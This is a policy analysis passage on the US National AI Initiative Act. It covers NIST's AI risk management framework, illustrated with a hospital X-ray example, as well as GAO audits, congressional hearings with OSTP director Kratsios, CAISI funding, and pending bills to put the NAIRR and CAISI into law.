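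NIST's March 2022 draft of the framework sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, "socio-technical" characteristics and guiding principles, with fairness and transparency among the guiding principles. By August, NIST had replaced this scheme with a single list of seven characteristics. That put fairness on the same level as reliability and security, as something an organization should check in each system. The August draft also referred to managing "bias", which the final version changed to "harmful bias". This is more precise, since not every statistical bias hurts someone.

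NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, two years and 25 days after the Act became law. NIST arguably still met the Act's two-year deadline, because the Act set no firm date for publication.

### The four functions in a hospital

The framework organizes risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves the patients it flags to the front of the radiologists' queue.

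**Govern** covers responsibilities and rules and applies at every stage. The hospital decides who can approve the purchase, who can switch the software off, and what the vendor must disclose about how it was built. It also plans what staff will do if the vendor withdraws the product or changes it without warning.

**Map** means working out the context and what could go wrong. The hospital writes down what the software is for and whom it affects, including patients whose scans move down the queue. Staff learn that the vendor trained the software mostly on images from fixed X-ray machines, but the intensive care unit uses portable machines, which often produce poorer images.

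**Measure** means testing for the risks the hospital has identified. Staff run the software on 1,000 old scans, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. It detects 92 of the 100, but only 14 of the 20 from portable machines, compared with 78 of the other 80. Staff also compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, and count the false alarms.

**Manage** means deciding what to do about the risks and then monitoring them. The hospital could reject the software, ask the vendor to improve it, or use it only for scans from fixed machines. If the hospital goes ahead, it needs a way for radiologists to report missed cases and a rule for when to stop using the software.

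The mapping step matters most in this example. Without it, staff would have had no reason to separate the two kinds of machine, and the overall figure of 92 percent would have hidden the problem. But the framework doesn't specify how many missed cases are too many. A second hospital could follow the same steps, get the same numbers, use the software everywhere and still correctly say it had applied the framework.

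### Who uses it, and how anyone would know

The strongest evidence of the framework's influence is in state law. Colorado's AI law, as signed in May 2024, requires organizations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management program. It names NIST's framework as one of the standards for judging whether that program is reasonable. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defense if they discover their own violations through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework. NIST published that profile in July 2024 as a supplement to its framework, covering 12 risks and suggesting about 200 actions.

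These laws give companies a legal reason to adopt the framework, which remains voluntary at the federal level. They also show that legislators consider it credible, but they are not evidence that it has made any AI system safer.

The federal government has been less firm about its own use of the framework. In March 2024, the White House budget office encouraged agencies to draw on it, in a memo that the Trump administration replaced in April 2025. House members from both parties proposed making it mandatory for agencies in January 2024, with an exception for national security systems, according to the compliance company Holistic AI. They tried again in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, which implies that agencies were still not required to use it.

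The evidence that companies follow the framework comes mostly from the companies themselves. At a House hearing in June 2025, the head of the AI company Moveworks praised NIST's standards and testified that they contain "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", as News From The States reported. That may well be true, but outsiders have no simple way to check, because NIST doesn't certify users of the framework and organizations don't have to publish their test results or explain which recommendations they skipped. By contrast, outside auditors can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, though the certificate mainly covers the company's procedures.

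NIST made the risk framework voluntary because Congress required it to. NIST also wanted organizations of any size to be able to adapt the framework to any sector. A hospital and a bank face different dangers, so a single pass-or-fail standard for both would make little sense. In addition, NIST is not a regulator and depends on companies to share their experience freely.

These are good reasons for NIST not to set binding rules itself. They are weaker arguments against disclosure, because an organization could publish what it tested and found without NIST setting any limit on risk. NIST left for future work the task of measuring whether the framework improves AI systems.

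### The order to revise it

The July 2025 AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The clearest target in the 2023 framework is a category under "govern" that prioritizes workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. An item under "measure" covers AI's environmental impact, and misinformation is discussed mainly in the generative AI profile.

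These deletions might change little for the hospital, which could still compare error rates between groups of patients. The Act also still requires the framework to define fairness and bias, so NIST can't drop those subjects unless Congress changes the law. The deletions may do more harm to the framework's reputation as a neutral technical document, since the order came from the White House rather than from the kind of public consultation that had shaped the original.

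It is unclear how far NIST has got with the revision or whether it has issued a new version. In January 2026, the House science committee listed the revision among the Action Plan's recommendations and described progress on several others, but reported no result for this one. The Wilson Center's August review of the plan doesn't cover it.

By revising the framework or its generative AI profile, NIST could change the standard in a state law without a vote in that state's legislature. Colorado's law, as signed, refers to the latest version of the framework, and the Texas law refers to the most recent version of the profile.

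## What GAO and congressional hearings found

GAO published three broad reports on federal AI requirements between December 2023 and September 2025. In the first two, GAO checked whether agencies had followed other laws and orders. In the third, it listed the Act's duties without checking whether anyone performs them. None of the three assesses how well the government has carried out the Act. The House science committee held a hearing in January 2026, partly to prepare for renewing the Act. In June, the committee approved bills to give the NAIRR and NIST's AI testing center a permanent basis in law.

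### Thirty-five recommendations, none based on the Act

GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) covered 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 uses of AI, most still in planning. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use, and two had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The table sorts them by the requirement behind each one.

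| What GAO asked for | Source of the requirement | Recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the inventory of AI uses | Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 15 | 0 |
| Plan to bring AI systems into line with the order or retire them | Executive Order 13960 | 10 | 0 |
| Publish a policy roadmap; use staff rotations to build AI expertise | Executive Order 13960 | 3 | 3 |
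| Plan for regulating AI, or tell agencies that they must | White House budget office memo M-21-06 | 5 | 1 |
| Issue guidance on government AI; define and forecast AI jobs | AI in Government Act of 2020 | 2 | 0 |

None of the 35 recommendations is based on the Act. The most closely related one is addressed to OSTP, which leads the Initiative but had never told agencies which of them the memo on regulation applied to. That was a lapse in coordination, although the Act did not create the duty to tell them. OSTP disagreed with the recommendation and had sent GAO no update by July 2024.

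Progress on the recommendations has been poor. GAO counted four as implemented in August 2024 and still only four in July 2025. One of the four was for the budget office to publish a roadmap of its AI policy work, and GAO accepted President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as fulfilling it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented that July.

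### Full marks for an order that was soon revoked

GAO's next report, *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), was much more favorable. GAO reviewed 13 of the more than 100 requirements in the Biden order and found that agencies had fully implemented all 13.

The 13 requirements GAO chose were all due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear product. They were easy to check but not representative, because the selection left out slower and vaguer work. Some required very little. Two only required officials to "consider" something, and the order itself created the White House AI Council. President Trump revoked the order a little over four months after GAO published its findings.

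The White House chief of staff's office coordinated work on Biden's 2023 order, and a task force on hiring AI specialists met weekly at first. Close attention from senior officials probably helped agencies meet the order's short deadlines. The Act's deadlines are spread over years and across administrations, so they are less likely to get that kind of attention.

In its 2024 report, GAO mentioned the Act only as background. The Biden order used the Act's definition of AI, and GAO listed the Initiative Office and NAIAC among seven bodies that coordinate federal AI work. GAO noted that the Initiative Office's director was then also the principal deputy US chief technology officer. In its 2025 description of the office, GAO didn't name the director or mention any other post the director held.

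### Nineteen duties out of 94

By September 2025, GAO had moved from assessing implementation to counting requirements. It found 94 current AI requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide effects. Nineteen of them, about a fifth, come from the Act.

| Responsible body | Requirements | From the Act |
|---|---|---|
| The President | 1 | 1 |
| Office of Management and Budget | 15 | 0 |
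| OSTP and the Select Committee on AI | 9 | 8 |
| Commerce Department, including NIST and NAIAC | 10 | 9 |
| General Services Administration | 3 | 0 |
| NSF | 5 | 1 |
| Federal agencies in general | 51 | 0 |
| Total | 94 | 19 |

The Act is the source of nearly all the AI duties that GAO listed for OSTP and the Commerce Department, but of none of the 51 that apply to agencies in general. Most of those 51 come from executive orders and budget office memos about how agencies buy and use AI. A President can change these orders and memos without Congress.

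GAO's count of 19 duties in the Act leaves out tasks that agencies had finished, such as the NAIRR Task Force's report, and those GAO did not consider government-wide, such as NOAA's AI center and the Energy Department's research program.

Thirteen of the 19 have no due date. The other six include the strategic plan, the yearly budget report and NAIAC's report to Congress, all of which have run late. GAO listed the legal deadlines for these documents but did not record whether or when they appeared. Two of the six have received little public attention: OSTP's yearly estimate of the Initiative Office's costs and the coordinated budget that the Select Committee must propose for the whole Initiative. An audit of those two would show whether anyone still plans the Initiative's spending as a single program.

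GAO's method has limits. For example, the 2019 executive order requires the Select Committee to give technical advice to the National Council for the American Worker. OSTP told GAO that this council no longer exists, but GAO kept the duty on its list because the order is still in effect.

The Office of Management and Budget, like OSTP, refused to meet the auditors. It also did not respond to the draft report. GAO made no new recommendations for agencies to answer or carry out.

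GAO does not appear to have published an audit devoted to the Act. The earlier reviews it summarized in 2024 covered agencies' own AI, including the Defense Department's AI purchasing and workforce and the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI in cybersecurity. The Act assigns NAIAC to judge the Initiative's progress against the Select Committee's metrics, but NAIAC has no meetings scheduled.

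### The majority's case for continuity

On 10 September 2025, the day after GAO released its list, OSTP director Michael Kratsios testified before a Senate subcommittee about the administration's AI Action Plan. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), Kratsios said that the Act had codified many activities in President Trump's 2019 order. He called this "an early template" for how the White House and Congress could work together. However, the Act became law as part of a defense bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto.

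Republicans on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee made a similar argument when Kratsios appeared before its research subcommittee on 14 January 2026. The committee had announced that the hearing would help it prepare legislation to reauthorize the Act. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, said in a statement that the administration's vision "closely aligns with the bipartisan work of this Committee". He pointed out that the Action Plan gave further direction to many of the agencies to which the Act had assigned AI research.

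Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, had led a House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force made 89 recommendations in December 2024. Obernolte said that many of them, including wider access to computing for researchers and better ways to test AI systems, match the Action Plan.

The majority is right about the programs. The administration has kept the NAIRR going, and the Action Plan relies on NSF, NIST and the Energy Department much as the Act does. Its case is weaker for the bodies that Congress created to run the Initiative and advise on it. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), published by Tech Policy Press, covers the whole January hearing and shows that only Babin mentioned the Act by name. Nobody asked Kratsios about the Initiative Office, NAIAC or the overdue strategic plan, although he leads the agency responsible for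 the office and the plan. This was a missed opportunity, because the hearing was meant to inform the Act's renewal.

Babin asked about one product of the Act, NIST's risk management framework, which NIST was to revise under the Action Plan. Kratsios answered that "political rhetoric" devalues NIST's work and that he wanted the agency to focus on the science of measurement. He did not say when the revision would be ready.

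### Objections about staff and grants

Democrats on both committees supported much of the Action Plan. Regarding the Act's agencies, their main complaint was that the administration was weakening the institutions it needed to carry out the plan.

At the Senate hearing, Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin said the administration had canceled over $800 million in NSF grants and $8.9 billion in National Institutes of Health grants. In January, Haley Stevens of Michigan told the House subcommittee that the 2026 budget cut NIST by $325 million and eliminated 500 jobs in its laboratory programs. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a former OSTP staff member, said that NIST had fired over 400 people and that NSF had lost more than a third of its staff.

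Valerie Foushee of North Carolina raised the cancellation of a $285 million award to an institute in her district that was using AI to improve chip manufacturing. The institute was created under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, so the cancellation concerns federal AI research in general, not the Initiative's own programs.

Kratsios had three main replies:

- **Priorities.** He said the administration had kept its proposed funding for AI consistent while trying to "right-size" the rest of the budget. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, he also cited $150 million in new money for the Energy Department's laboratories to prepare scientific data for use in AI.
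- **Staffing.** He defended reorganizing agencies around their legal duties and the President's goals. He also said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in the Tech Force, a new program to bring technologists into government.
- **Responsibility.** He said he was not familiar with the firings at NIST or the canceled award in North Carolina, and referred questions about the award to the Commerce Department.

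Stevens described a proposed budget cut as if it had already taken effect. *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the administration had proposed cutting NIST by 28 percent, but Congress was about to pass roughly level funding. Job losses are harder for Congress to reverse, because restoring an agency's budget does not bring back the experts who have left.

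Kratsios's first reply also doesn't settle the matter. The 2026 request for AI research was lower than the previous one, although the two totals may not be comparable. Even with steady AI funding, NSF and NIST need people to choose projects, run competitions and write technical guidance. Interest in the Tech Force is poor evidence that they have those people, since those who express interest may not be hired. The Democrats' figures, however, cover whole agencies and don't show how many of the lost staff or canceled grants were connected with AI.

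### CAISI and its budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models and works with companies on voluntary standards. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed and reorganized it in June 2025. The Act doesn't mention it and no other law establishes it, so a Commerce secretary can change its purpose or close it.

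Obernolte wants to fix that. He argued in January that the work needs continuity and that it is unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand new agency" to do it. When he asked whether Congress should put CAISI into law, Kratsios called the center very important but did not answer yes or no. Kratsios had earlier answered a written Senate question on the same point by promising only to work with senators on legislation related to NIST.

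Kratsios told the House subcommittee that there was too much emphasis on testing "a small handful of frontier models", meaning the most capable systems. He expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to particular jobs, and wanted NIST to develop reliable ways to measure them. But the Commerce Department has told CAISI to assess national security risks from advanced models, including their potential to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two kinds of work need different experts, and a small center like CAISI would struggle to do both well.

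Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. It would also rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the same initials.

The House science committee approved the bill 29-0 on 25 June 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million a year in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, a difference of $480 million over six years. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. Babin agreed that the figure should go up but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift a limit on how many technical experts the center could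 hire.

The disagreement was therefore mainly about tactics, and it did not divide the parties. Obernolte's higher figure for one center alone would have exceeded the $93.7 million that the Act authorized for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2025. Appropriators have so far provided at most half of the lower figure.

In June the committee adopted two amendments that would give CAISI more work within the same $20 million. One, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, would require CAISI to assess trends in AI research carried out by AI systems, according to the House Science Committee. The other, from Bill Foster of Illinois, concerns standards for AI agents. Both members had raised related subjects with Kratsios in January. When Whitesides asked about AI systems that improve themselves, Kratsios favored funding research on the subject but warned against regulating "hypothetical harms".

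### Renewing the Act piece by piece

At the same meeting, the committee voted 29-0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. Supporters, including Obernolte in June, have argued that the NAIRR is a way to keep advanced research from moving entirely into large companies. In 2025, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told the committee that "We simply cannot compete against China" without the NAIRR, according to NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. NYU supported the point by noting that the pilot had awarded more than 150 grants of resources. That shows demand, but judging the effect on competition with China would require knowing what the researchers achieved and whether they could have done it without the NAIRR.

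The unanimous votes make passage look more likely than it is. The committee also approved the CREATE AI Act in 2024, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Committees in both chambers approved bills that year to authorize an AI center at NIST, and those failed too. Members of the science committee have agreed fairly easily, but getting a bill through the full House and Senate has been difficult, especially while members are also fighting over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

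Some lawmakers want to combine the two debates. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader framework that would put both CAISI and the NAIRR into law, override many state AI laws, and include provisions on the safety of advanced models. The research programs could benefit from being part of a bill that the White House and industry care about, but the limits on state laws could also keep that bill from passing. Congress twice removed such limits from larger bills in 2025 after members of both parties objected.

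Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, announced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill would create a program inside OSTP through which companies could ask for two-year exemptions from federal rules that hold back their AI products. This would give OSTP a role in regulation that the 2020 Act does not.

| Measure | What it would do for the Act's programs or agencies | Last confirmed step |
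|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) | Establish the NAIRR in law | House committee approval, 29-0, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year | House committee approval, 29-0, June 2026 |
| Obernolte-Trahan framework | Establish both in law, along with limits on state AI laws | Bipartisan draft, June 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | Create an exemption program inside OSTP | Announced in the Senate, September 2025 |

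There is no clear sign that any of these measures had become law by early December 2026, or that the full House had voted on either of the two committee bills. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The committee approved ten bills in all that day. Several would extend work that the Act gave to NIST and NSF, such as preparing federal data for use in AI and teaching AI in schools. But according to the House Science Committee's summaries, none would renew the Act's expired funding authorizations, extend the Initiative beyond January 2031, revive the Initiative Office and NAIAC, or have GAO review the Initiative. The committee's only new assignment for GAO was to study liquid cooling for AI computers.
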